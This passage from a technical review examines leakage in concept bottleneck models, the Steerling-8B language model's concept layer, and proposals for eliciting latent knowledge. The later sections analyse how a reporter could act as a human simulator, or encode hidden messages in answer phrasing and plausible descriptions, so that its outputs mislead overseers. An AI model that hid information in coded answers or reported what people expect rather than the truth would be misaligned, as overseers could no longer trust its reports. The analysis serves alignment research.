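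A larger task head could reduce leakage because it relies less on extra information from the concept head, or increase leakage because it can decode fainter signals. None of these studies measured leakage while increasing the head's size step by step. Parisini and colleagues trained every joint model for 200 passes through the data, so their results don't show whether longer training makes leakage worse. Of these pressures, only λ has something like a dose–response curve, and it comes from small image and tabular models.

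### Independent training and hard concepts

In independent training, the task head trains only on true concept values, so it can't learn a code in the concept outputs. Those outputs may still contain extra information, which a new task head trained on them could exploit. Thresholding the outputs removes most of that information, and Parisini and colleagues call the combination of independent training and thresholding leak-free. Makonnen and colleagues, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, say that hard (thresholded) concepts still leak, though less. The two views are compatible because Mahinpei and colleagues trained the task head on thresholded outputs rather than on true concept values.

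The cost is usually accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained bird classifiers in all four combinations:

| Training | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Independent | 63.9% | 64.4% |

In Park's bird models, which used joint training, the difference in accuracy was much smaller, with 67.5% for soft concepts and 67.3% for hard ones. On CIFAR-100, with a small network, soft concepts reached 39.3% and hard ones 38.0%. Park also presents a hard design that beat the soft models on both datasets, with 72.4% on the birds and 40.0% on CIFAR-100. It assigns each image to a mixture of typical concept combinations, such as "black wings and a black body", so it can represent which concepts tend to occur together. If a person corrects one concept, the model updates the others by Bayes' rule. It stayed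 at or near chance in the shuffled-label test, so it did not gain its accuracy the way the label-free model does.

Even a better hard design can't supply information missing from the concept list, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained model did poorly with only 22 bird concepts.

### A separate channel for unnamed information

If the answer depends on information outside the list of concepts, a designer can add a separate channel for it. Makonnen and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Havasi and colleagues that adds a channel of unnamed hard values beside the hard concepts. It also predicts the concepts in sequence, so each prediction can use earlier ones. According to Park, this model identified 69.2% of the birds. The sequential predictions make it slow when there are many concepts, and updating the earlier concepts after a correction requires random sampling. Galliamov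 and colleagues also report that the extra channel makes interventions less effective. Correcting the named concepts can change the answer less when the task head has learned more from that channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga's defense of leakage, published in June 2026, starts from the same problem. Since he regards incomplete concept lists as the norm, he wants researchers to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. To make his idea of benign leakage precise, he splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

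sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

R is all the remainders together, and "₋ᵢ" means all concepts except the i-th. The first condition requires the remainders to contain all the information in the input that helps predict the answer and is missing from the named concepts. The second requires C̄ᵢ to add as much information about the answer as the true concept would. In the hospital's model, bone density would belong in R, and the presence of a fracture in C̄.

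To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga penalizes wrong answers when every named concept has its true value. The task head must then learn to use corrected concepts together with whatever the remainders contain. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimizing this penalty achieves sufficiency. He argues only informally that it also achieves localization, because networks tend to find simple solutions, and using the concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

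The penalty worked well in his experiments. When he trained his bird model with 500 unnamed activations, interventions improved its performance with the penalty but worked poorly without it. He also compared the five largest task-head weights for each species with those of an independently trained model. With the penalty, an average of 4.31 of the five matched, about as many as for two independently trained models with different random starts (4.45). Without it, only 2.01 matched. He concludes that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the claim that leakage makes models uninterpretable can't be falsified until its proponents define "interpretable".

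Parisini and colleagues had set out the opposing case a year earlier. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the named concepts. If the activation for "tumor grade" also encodes this information, a clinician who corrects the grade may change the model's estimate of the spread. Moving the information to an unnamed channel avoids this, but the clinician still can't check that part of the decision, and the model may stop using the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether the true concepts predict the answer. They would conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model if the concepts fail this test and no further labels are available.

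Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can harm interventions, especially when the data change. He doesn't try to rebut the safety concerns, which he considers general problems of neural networks. His results are good evidence for a model that people can correct. They are weaker evidence on whether people can trust its named outputs, because neither concept accuracy nor task-head weights measure what other information an activation carries. The new penalty also trains the model to perform well under intervention, so that performance is weaker as independent evidence.

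### Limiting the information that reaches a concept

A designer can also penalize the concept outputs for carrying information about the input. Galliamov and colleagues train the network to maximize:

I(Z; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β · I(X; Ĉ)

Z is the layer below the concept outputs. The first two terms favor outputs that reflect what the network has detected and that predict the answer, and the third penalizes everything the outputs reveal about the input X. On the birds, the penalty raised the accuracy of a soft joint model from 70.8% to about 72.7% and lowered its Oracle Impurity Score from 4.69 to about 2.0. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on a varied set of object photographs but hardly changed on animal photographs.

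There are reasons to doubt that this remedy reduces leakage. The Oracle Impurity Score doesn't measure task leakage. It was also 3.77 for the hard model with independent training, which should leak very little, so a fall to 2.0 is difficult to interpret. The second term of the objective rewards any information that helps predict the answer, including bone density hidden in a fracture output. Galliamov and colleagues also estimated that the outputs of ordinary bottlenecks revealed less about the input than those of models with the penalty. They suggest that ordinary models discard too much useful information. Tests of six values of β were inconclusive, so the effect of a stronger penalty is unknown.

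Other designs restrict the evidence behind each concept output. The small image patches that Saralajew and colleagues used made it hard for an output to depend on the whole bird, but adding the task loss still made the outputs much less accurate. The Grounding DINO model that Debole and colleagues tested is less strict. It keeps only labels for which the annotator can draw a convincing box around the concept, and it can train on the contents of the box. Its leakage score was lower than the ordinary bottleneck's on drawn shapes but more than twice as high on faces. In both designs, the task loss can still affect a concept output's exact value.

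### When the labels are wrong

None of these remedies corrects labeling errors. Independent training, for example, shields the concept head from the task loss, so the head gets even less training signal to detect a hairline fracture that its labels wrongly mark as absent.

A truthful output can be scored as leaky, because leakage is measured against the concept labels even where they are wrong. Of the hospital's 10,000 scans, 1,000 show a fracture, and 200 of those have the label "no fracture". If every patient with a fracture needs a cast and nobody else does, a truthful hard output determines who needs a cast, so I(Ĉ; Y)/H(Y) is 1. For the labels, the same ratio is about 0.70. The truthful output therefore gets a task leakage score of 0.30, while an output that matches the labels gets 0. A hospital that chose λ or its final model by this score would favor the head that misses hairline fractures.

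*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* separates such errors from leakage and stresses that they persist without it. A bottleneck fitted to a finished network often learns its concepts from a different set of images, where the concepts may look different. The paper adapts a known bound for this case:

error on the task's images ≤ error on the labeled images + ½ · d + other terms

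Here d measures how well a classifier can tell the two sets of images apart, and the other terms cover sampling error and the error of the best single rule for both sets. If a simple classifier easily separates the sets, the concept outputs may be unreliable on the new images even if they were accurate on the old ones. When the labels come from a vision-language model instead, the paper attributes the problem to systematic errors, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together.

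The hospital could use the first check to see whether its wrist scans differ from the scans its labelers annotated. The check would not reveal the missed hairline fractures, because the labelers would make the same mistake on both sets.

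## What happened to named concepts in an 8-billion-parameter language model?

Steerling-8B uses named concepts on a much larger scale than the image models described so far. It has 33,732 of them and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the first release in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June.

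Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues had already built a language model with a concept bottleneck in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). According to Madsen and colleagues, that work used ChatGPT to define the concepts for a few datasets of reviews and news. The concepts for news articles included "sport" and "business". A person can check such labels quickly, but the labels cover a narrow range of text. A general language model writes about almost anything, so Guide Labs needed a far longer list of concepts and an automatic way to label a whole training corpus.

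### Labels from a chain of models

Guide Labs' annotation system, Atlas, begins with 6.6 million documents split into 44 million chunks, each usually a few sentences long. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "gaming" or "how-to". Madsen and colleagues chose it because it was the smallest model they tried that reliably followed the required format.

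They then sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters of similar meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters. Mistral generated a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, and near-duplicates were merged. The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels. About 33,606 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 cover demographic references, and only 8 are relevant to alignment.

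Finally, a smaller network called the annotator learned from 2.3 million tagged chunks and labeled the full corpus of about 11 billion. Steerling's labels therefore come from the annotator, which learned the concepts mostly from Mistral's tags.

Mistral also rated how well each label fit its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks 2.94. A score of 2, which means "weakly present" or only tangentially related, counted as a success. Human raters scored small samples of the tags and derived concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, so Mistral was not especially lenient.

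These ratings cover only the labels that a chunk received, so they don't measure how many labels are missing. Missing labels matter because Steerling's concept loss treats each one as a "no". The annotator can assign only a limited number of concepts to a chunk, so a chunk that expresses many concepts may not get labels for all of them. If Mistral consistently overlooks subtle legal advice, as the hospital's labelers overlook hairline fractures, the annotator can learn to overlook it too, and the quality check won't detect the missing labels.

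### Do people recognize the names?

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues had people check the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name, and rated whether the words formed a recognizable concept. Of their ratings, 55% were "recognizable", 27% were "borderline" and 17% were "incoherent or noisy".

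In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fit the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

Mistral therefore names word lists at least as well as these participants did. But the participants never saw the labeled texts, so the study doesn't test whether the annotator applies "legal advice" to the right passages. The annotator could miss half of all legal advice even if the cluster of legal words has a good name.

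### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder

Steerling learns by filling in tokens that training has masked. At each position, its main network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would pass h straight to a final layer that scores every possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a direction Kᵢ, which is a learned list of 4,096 numbers. k̂ is the sum of kᵢKᵢ over all the named concepts. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabeled "unknown" concepts. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

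The final layer is linear, so each part adds a separate, exact amount to every token's score. For example, a user can see how much "legal advice" raised the score of "attorney". However, the three parts add up to h unless training drops or replaces one of them, so the final layer still receives everything the main network computed. The split only records which part of it has a name. Like the designs discussed earlier, this gives the model a separate channel for unnamed information, so there is less pressure to encode that information in a named activation.

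Training combines four losses with equal weights:

| Loss | What it penalizes | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language modeling | Wrong predictions of masked tokens | The main network and the concept module |
| Concept | Disagreement with the annotator's labels | The main network and the named concepts |
| Reconstruction | Information left over after the named and unknown concepts | The unknown concepts only |
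| Independence | Linear overlap between the named and unknown parts | The unknown concepts only |

Steerling's concept loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts. The earlier formula for joint training adds up the concept losses instead, so the equivalent λ is about 0.00003. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 in their bird experiments. The tasks and architectures differ, so the two values are only loosely comparable, but the labels for any single concept clearly have little weight in Steerling's total loss.

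A label also applies to a whole chunk, while Steerling computes an activation at every token. To compare them, Madsen and colleagues combine the activations k₁, k₂, … at the masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Suppose a chunk has 100 masked tokens and "legal advice" has an activation of 0.02 at each. The chunk's probability is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, even though every activation is close to zero. One activation of 0.87 and 99 activations of zero would give the same probability, and so the same loss. The concept loss therefore doesn't determine what an activation of 0.02 or 0.87 means at a particular token.

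The model cannot see the masked tokens, so its concept output at those positions predicts what the missing text is about. The label comes from the full chunk, so it may refer to words that are still visible, even when the masked tokens are only words like "the" and "of". Training then rewards a high activation for legal advice on tokens near the advice as well as on the advice itself.

### Teacher forcing

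The language modeling loss can push the named activations to carry information beyond their concepts, which is the leakage described earlier. Madsen and colleagues limit this with teacher forcing. With a set probability, they replace k̂ with the value it would have if every activation matched the annotator's labels. In those cases, the final layer has to work with the labels, so it can't learn to use extra information in the activations.

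Independent training always gives the final layer the concept labels instead of the model's own predictions. That would create a problem for Steerling, because no labels are available when people use the model, and the final layer would have had no practice with the predictions. The probability of using labels therefore started at 1 and fell to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining, the long first stage on 1.2 trillion tokens. It fell to 0 during mid-training, a shorter stage on 150 billion tokens, and stayed there while the model learned to follow instructions.

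In a test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, concept alignment depended on the teacher-forcing probability. Alignment was measured by having Mistral rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes most match the concept's name. It rose to about 3.7 when the teacher-forcing probability stayed at 0.5 or above, but stalled near 2.6 when that probability fell to 0 during pretraining. Language benchmark scores were about the same in both cases, so a designer who checked only those would have missed the difference.

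Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual, which would leave no information outside the named and unknown concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, leveled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and language modeling loss stayed well above that of the model with a residual. They kept the residual because they could not tell how this performance gap would grow in a larger model.

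### Larger models did better

Madsen and colleagues track four measures: concept loss, independence loss, concept alignment and concept contribution, which is the share of the token scores that comes from named and unknown concepts instead of the residual. They trained a series of small models, and all four measures improved as they increased the computing power used for training. This held for both diffusion models like Steerling and ordinary models that predict the next token.

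More parameters mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while more training data mainly improved alignment. Among the small diffusion models with concepts, the largest used about 30 times as much compute as the smallest, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest. The researchers fitted curves to the small models' results and compared the forecasts with Steerling's results after mid-training.

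| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from model size and data | Steerling-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Most forecasts were close, even though they extrapolated far beyond the small models. The exception was independence loss, which was lower than the forecast from compute alone but more than twice the forecast from model size and data, even though curves based on size and data had fitted the small models better. So it's unclear whether the named and unknown parts of a larger model will separate as well as the small models suggest.

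### Longer training was less kind

Steerling's pretraining shows how one model changed as training continued, which the comparison between models doesn't. Concept alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and ended at 3.73. Concept loss fell early and then rose slowly. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run but rose sharply in the final third, to a peak of about 2.7. Only concept contribution clearly improved over the run, from 0.62 to 0.85.

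Madsen and colleagues say independence loss rose because the model was relying more on its own concept predictions while the typical share of masked tokens was climbing from 20% toward 80%. With less supervision and less visible text, the named and unknown concepts came to represent overlapping information.

This run can't separate the two causes. Teacher forcing for the named concepts reached its floor of 0.5 halfway through, well before the sharp rise. In the final third, only the masking and the corresponding schedule for the unknown concepts were still changing. A shorter test showed that heavy masking damages knowledge. After 10 billion more tokens, the model scored 28.0% on MMLU, a broad exam, with heavy masking and 41.6% with uniform masking. But that test compared benchmark scores, so it doesn't establish what caused the overlap.

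In earlier short trials on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the two masking schedules had performed almost equally well, and Madsen and colleagues report that the overlap was not visible at that scale. A designer who tests named concepts in small, short runs could therefore miss problems that appear only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens.

The measures after each stage were:

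| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Independence loss fell during mid-training, even though teacher forcing was being phased out. So a model's concepts don't inevitably become entangled when it relies on its own predictions. But mid-training also returned to uniform masking, added a second independence penalty, dropped the residual more often, and limited each prediction to the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones. Any of these changes could have helped lower the loss.

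Instruction training then raised the loss to 2.863, its highest value after any stage. The accompanying text calls this a decrease, but it also describes more overlap, which fits an increase. Masking was uniform and teacher forcing was already off, so neither schedule explains the rise. Madsen and colleagues suggest the concepts in an assistant's answer may differ sharply from those in the user's message, which would make them harder to predict.

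The formula for independence loss gives a larger value for the same correlation when the calculation includes more masked tokens or the vectors are longer. The three values are comparable only if those conditions were similar, so the size of these changes may be misleading.

### What a concept loss of 0.002 means

A concept loss of 0.002 sounds excellent, but almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk, so a predictor that ignores the text can also score well. Suppose a chunk has m labels on average, and the predictor gives every concept the same probability, p = m / 33,732. Its average loss is:

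−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

When Madsen and colleagues checked the annotator, it had assigned 4.93 million labels to about 597,000 chunks, or 8.3 per chunk. This sample contained extra examples of rare concepts, so the average for the full corpus may differ. A slightly better predictor would also account for some concepts being more common than others. The last column shows an illustrative case in which 1,000 common concepts receive half of all labels.

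| Labels per chunk | Loss if all concepts are equally common | Loss if 1,000 concepts get half the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.0013 |
| 8.3 | 0.0023 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0024 |

Steerling's loss is 0.002 when rounded to three decimals, so the actual value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025. It may be well below what a predictor could achieve from frequencies alone, or no lower. The loss fell as the small models grew, which suggests that they learned more than frequencies, but we can't tell from the rounded figure how much more.

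The average also obscures how well the model predicts the concepts that matter most for safety. If each of the 8 alignment labels applied to 1% of chunks, and the model had learned nothing about them except that frequency, the labels would together add only about 0.000013 to the concept loss. The reported figure would therefore still be 0.002 even if all eight outputs were useless.

Even a loss close to zero would show only that Steerling agrees with the annotator, including where the annotator is wrong.

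### What the other measures leave out

Concept alignment tests whether a concept, when active, pushes the output toward suitable words. The judge sees the concept's name, its description and the tokens its direction promotes, but not its activations on any text. A "legal advice" concept that promotes "attorney" and "liability" can therefore score 5 even if its activation is high for cake recipes and low for contracts.

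Alignment is also less independent evidence after pretraining. During mid-training, Madsen and colleagues added four short phases to make the model respond to steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the hidden state so that the concept appears in the output. One of the new losses rewarded the model for putting probability on words typical of the added concept. Alignment measures something very similar, so part of its small rise from 3.73 to 3.77 may be a direct result of this training.

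Concept contribution counts the named and unknown concepts together. If named concepts supplied 5% of the token scores and unknown ones 84%, the contribution would be 0.89, about the same as the final model's. A high value shows that the residual is small, but it doesn't show that most of a prediction comes from named concepts.

Independence loss comes closest to testing whether a named concept carries extra content, but it compares the total of the named concepts with the total of the unknown ones. If information about a writer's gender moved from the unknown concepts into "sports", the overlap between the two totals might not rise. The sports activation would then carry information about gender as well as sports, with no increase in the independence loss.

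Steering provides some evidence that the directions have the effects their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues steered the pretrained model toward 72 random concepts and had Mistral rate the results from 0 to 2. The target concept scored 1.07 on average, compared with 0.03 without steering and 0.91 when the prompt described the concept instead. But text quality scored 0.97 with steering and 1.59 with the prompt. For less frequent concepts, roughly a third of the concept outputs stayed near zero no matter how strongly the researchers added the direction.

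Mid-training as a whole raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. In a shorter trial on 10 billion tokens, adding the steering phases raised the concept score only slightly, from 1.21 to 1.24, but raised the quality score more, from 0.99 to 1.14. Steerling became easier to control, but these scores don't measure whether its concept outputs are correct when nobody is steering. A direction can reliably make the model write about law even if the direction's activation is a poor indicator of whether a passage contains legal advice.

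### An outside test

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the first release of Steerling on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action. Steerling flagged 51 of the 144 hazardous cases (35%) and 30% of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

They then tried to correct Steerling's mistakes by setting concept activations by hand. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards. The table gives results for the physician-written cases, where Steerling had missed 85 hazards and detected 47.

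| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard-related concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Setting the chosen concepts to 0 worked no better than setting random ones to 0, and setting them to higher values didn't help either. Much of the change in Steerling's answers may be due to chance, because the researchers generated the baseline answers with random sampling. Steerling flagged 36% of the hazards in these cases. If each new answer were independent of the first and flagged hazards at that rate, Steerling would correct 36% of its misses and lose 64% of its detections, which is close to the result for random concepts.

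Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concept activations having very little influence, since 99.92% of them were below 0.01. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because most concepts should be near zero in any one text, and about 27 of the 33,732 concepts were still above 0.01 in each case. The paper also calls the vocabulary medical, although only about 8% of the concepts fall under medicine.

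The experiment is good evidence that people can't yet fix this model's medical errors by adjusting its concepts, but weaker evidence about whether the concept outputs are true. The researchers selected concepts by their activations instead of their names, and the average activation of the selected concepts was almost the same for detected hazards (0.053) as for missed ones (0.051). A better test would compare each concept's output with doctors' judgments of whether the named condition is present in the case.

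Basu and colleagues also added racial or ethnic descriptors to the physician-written cases, and hundreds of concept activations differed significantly between the groups. The vocabulary has only 38 labels for demographic references, so most of the affected concepts must have been about something else. One would expect this pattern if activations for unrelated concepts also carried information about race. However, some of the differences may be legitimate, for example in a concept about health inequality, and a statistically significant difference can be tiny.

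Steerling's training ended with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, so these results don't cover reinforcement learning. Madsen and colleagues propose rewards based on concepts as a next step, so that training would also shape which concepts the model uses to make decisions.

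## Does making a model rely on its own concept answers keep them honest?

Most remedies for leakage limit how far the task can influence the concept outputs. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022) propose a method for eliciting latent knowledge that would instead increase this influence. The model would depend on its reporter's answers for its own predictions, so a wrong answer would make those predictions less accurate. They hope that training on the task will then correct errors that labelers can't see.

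### A predictor that has to ask

In the original vault story, the reporter is an extra output on a predictor that works without it. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar split the predictor in two and put the reporter between the parts. An encoder processes the first half of a video, and a decoder predicts the second half. The decoder has no access to the encoder's internal state, so it can only send the reporter questions in ordinary language and use the answers.

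The prediction error trains the whole system. The decoder learns by reinforcement learning, because choosing the next question is an action. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, which is meant to keep its answers in normal English.

Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera in the first half of the video, and the screen tears in the second half. If the decoder sends the question "Is anything blocking the camera?", a direct translator outputs "yes", and the decoder can allow for a tear. A human simulator outputs "no", and the decoder predicts more footage of a diamond in a quiet room. The simulator's answers leave out anything the encoder inferred that a person would not, so they should lead to worse predictions.

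A concept bottleneck with joint training already works in a similar way, but with a fixed list of concepts instead of open-ended questions.

### When would the simulator predict worse?

The argument assumes that translation into human terms loses little of what the decoder needs. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) suggests that this can be true in education. One language model summarized what a student knows, based on the student's past answers. A second model, the decoder, predicted the student's other answers from the summary alone, and its accuracy could serve as the reward for training the first. Its accuracy was typically within 2% of prediction without the bottleneck. When GPT-4o received perfect summaries of simulated students, it predicted 98% of their answers correctly.

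But the simulated students were easy to describe, because a program defined each one by four arithmetic skills and a few misconceptions. Even then, a summary could be useful but slightly inaccurate. For example, one student made mistakes in problems involving the number 6, and a trained model wrote that the student had difficulty multiplying by "6 or 7".

The internal state of a language model is harder to describe. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev trained a model to translate another model's activations into text, and GPT-5 then answered yes-or-no questions from that text. Linear probes on the same activations were more accurate on all six tasks. For recognizing the past tense, the probes scored 97.5% and the text 94.5%, but for identifying the language of a passage, the probes scored 99.5% and the text 50.7%, about chance. Adding multilingual training text raised that 50.7%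 to 78.5%, so the losses partly reflect a poor translator rather than the limits of English. Still, training can only select among the reporters it reaches, so if the available translators lose a lot of information, a reporter that uses some other scheme may predict better.

The argument also assumes that some training cases require an understanding that people lack. The reward can only correct deceptions that eventually show up in the data. For the hospital's scan reader, this means hairline fractures must affect the outcomes it predicts. If they all healed without treatment, missing them would not make its predictions worse. Similarly, a fake screen that never tears doesn't affect the second half of the video, so the simulator's wrong answer still leads to the right prediction.

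It also matters who uses the answers. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding a reporter for helping a person predict the video, but it expects the human simulator to do this better than the translator. The simulator can use the predictor's forecast of the whole video to describe a world that would produce this footage if everything worked as the person expects.

### Messages hidden in the answers

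The Alignment Research Center grouped the proposal with others that reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, the other AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations. All of these proposals share the weakness that an answer can be useful without being true.

The simplest way to hide a message is in the phrasing. "Yes", "Yes, it is" and "It is" mean the same thing, but a reporter and a decoder that train together could use them to stand for three different facts. A reporter can also give arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. Suppose the camera can't see one corner of the vault, so the training data contain no confident answers about it. The reporter can then answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the corner in any way that helps the decoder. Each question doubles the number of possible messages:

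2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages, or 20 bits

Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one of about a million versions of the second half of the video. True answers may carry far less information. If all 20 depend only on whether the corner is empty or contains the thief's equipment, they carry at most 1 bit in total. A reporter rewarded only for usefulness would do better using its answers as a code for the video than answering truthfully.

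Many entrants in the center's contest tried to prevent this by allowing only a few answers to each question and requiring the answers to be consistent. If only 1,000 of the million combinations describe a possible corner, the answers can carry at most about 10 bits. The reporter also has to find a consistent combination that carries the right message, which may take much more computation.

The center's harder counterexample gets around these fixes. Many different situations could explain the same footage. The reporter encodes its message by choosing one that a person would find possible, then describes it consistently. Designers can exclude irrelevant questions, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. But where tampering is possible, the footage leaves a lot open, including whether tampering has occurred, so the answer to that most important question can become part of the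 code. The center isn't sure that a network could compute such a code efficiently. It treats this possibility as an extra pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only under it.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar anticipated hidden messages. They suggest penalizing answers that are long or have high entropy (meaning they vary unpredictably), as well as exchanges that a classifier can tell apart from human ones. An entropy penalty discourages a code if the coded answers vary more than the true ones, as in the example of the corner. A later comment defends their proposal more narrowly, but concedes that simple measures like this don't solve the general case and names the harder counterexample. The penalty also applies equally to true and coded information, so a strong penalty could suppress useful true answers.

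Their proposal lists another failure that requires no code. The reporter could remain a human simulator while the decoder queries it for basic information, such as what the input was. The decoder could then reconstruct the footage and infer from it what the thief is doing. Its predictions would be good, but the reporter's answers about the diamond would still be wrong.

Experiments had already shown that communicating networks can form private codes. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found that networks trained to produce natural language can drift away from it when the reward depends only on completing a task. Requiring the output to be plausible English and to match images reduced the drift.

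Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, showed that two networks can develop a code even when every message is a true sentence written by a person. A speaker network saw two cartoon scenes and had to tell a listener network which one was the target, using only captions that people had written for the target. In one case it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only have guessed, but the listener picked the right scene. A choice among five captions can convey up to 2.3 bits, and identifying one of two scenes takes only one bit.

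The code grew stronger as training was allowed to change more of the two networks:

| What the reward could change | Network listener correct | Human listeners correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the speaker ranks captions | 88% | 92% |
| Also how the speaker processes images | 92% | 90% |
| Also how the listener processes images | 96% | 88% |

### Compressing the predictor's state

Other entrants proposed restricting what the reporter can see. A separate model would compress the predictor's state into a short summary with enough information to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the camera footage. A human simulator needs the footage, so the entrants hoped that only a direct translator could still work.

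The Alignment Research Center's counterexample moves the human simulator into the compressor. The compressor works out what a person would believe from the footage and stores only a short code for the resulting answers. The code doesn't reveal the footage, but it preserves all the person's mistakes. It can also be shorter than an honest summary, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to a person. The simplest way to compute the code would require listing every possible world, so this may not be feasible. The center expects the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

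### Why isolation and usefulness pull in different directions

Hidden messages and leakage have the same cause. Two parts of a system are trained together, and the objective rewards any information passing between them that improves the prediction. The labels constrain only some of that information. They barely constrain the exact value of a soft activation, and they don't constrain the phrasing of a written answer at all.

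The hospital example shows how this interacts with labeling errors. Its 10,000 scans include 1,000 fractures, and the labelers miss the 200 that are hairline. Suppose patients need a cast only if they have a fracture, every fracture needs one, and the task head receives only the fracture output. That output is 0.99 for large fractures and 0.01 for healthy wrists. The table compares four possible outputs for the hairline fractures.

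| Output on hairline fractures | Average concept loss | Lowest possible task loss | Thresholded answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.096 | No fracture |
| 0.02 | 0.0103 | 0 | No fracture |
| 0.51 | 0.0241 | 0 | Fracture |
| 0.99 | 0.1020 | 0 | Fracture |

Independent training leads to an output of 0.01, which matches the labelers' answers. The task head then can't distinguish the hairline fractures from healthy wrists, so the best it can do is give all 9,200 scans a 2.2% chance of needing a cast.

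Joint training with soft outputs favors a concept output of about 0.02. This gives the task head the information that there is a hairline fracture while matching the labels almost perfectly. Its total loss is lower than that of copying the labelers unless λ exceeds about 475, and lower than that of the two truthful options at any positive λ. The network has detected the fracture and uses it to recommend a cast, but a doctor who reads the concept output still sees "no fracture".

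Isolating the concept head therefore preserves the labelers' errors, while rewarding usefulness can lead the network to hide the correction in a code. Thresholding the outputs before they reach the task head can avoid both problems. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.02 then both become 0, so the network can signal the hairline fracture only by reporting a fracture. Raising the output from 0.01 to 0.51 adds 0.014 to the concept loss but reduces the task loss by 0.096, so the reward that produced the code now favors the correct answer as long as λ is below about 7.

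This works less well when there are many concepts. If the labelers are evenly split on whether certain wrists are swollen, the model can change its "swelling" answer on those scans with almost no penalty, and so use that answer to carry the message instead. Consistency checks can make such codes harder to use, but only where the answers to different questions constrain one another.

Training on the task can also introduce errors where the labelers were right. Suppose another 200 patients have a torn ligament and no fracture, but also need a cast. If the network has no other output that can report the ligament, it can lower its task loss by reporting "fracture" for them. The arithmetic is nearly the same as before, so a λ low enough to correct the missed hairline fractures is probably also low enough to introduce this error. A separate output for torn ligaments would reduce the pressure to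 report false fractures. Training on the task makes a concept output more truthful only when the task requires that particular fact.

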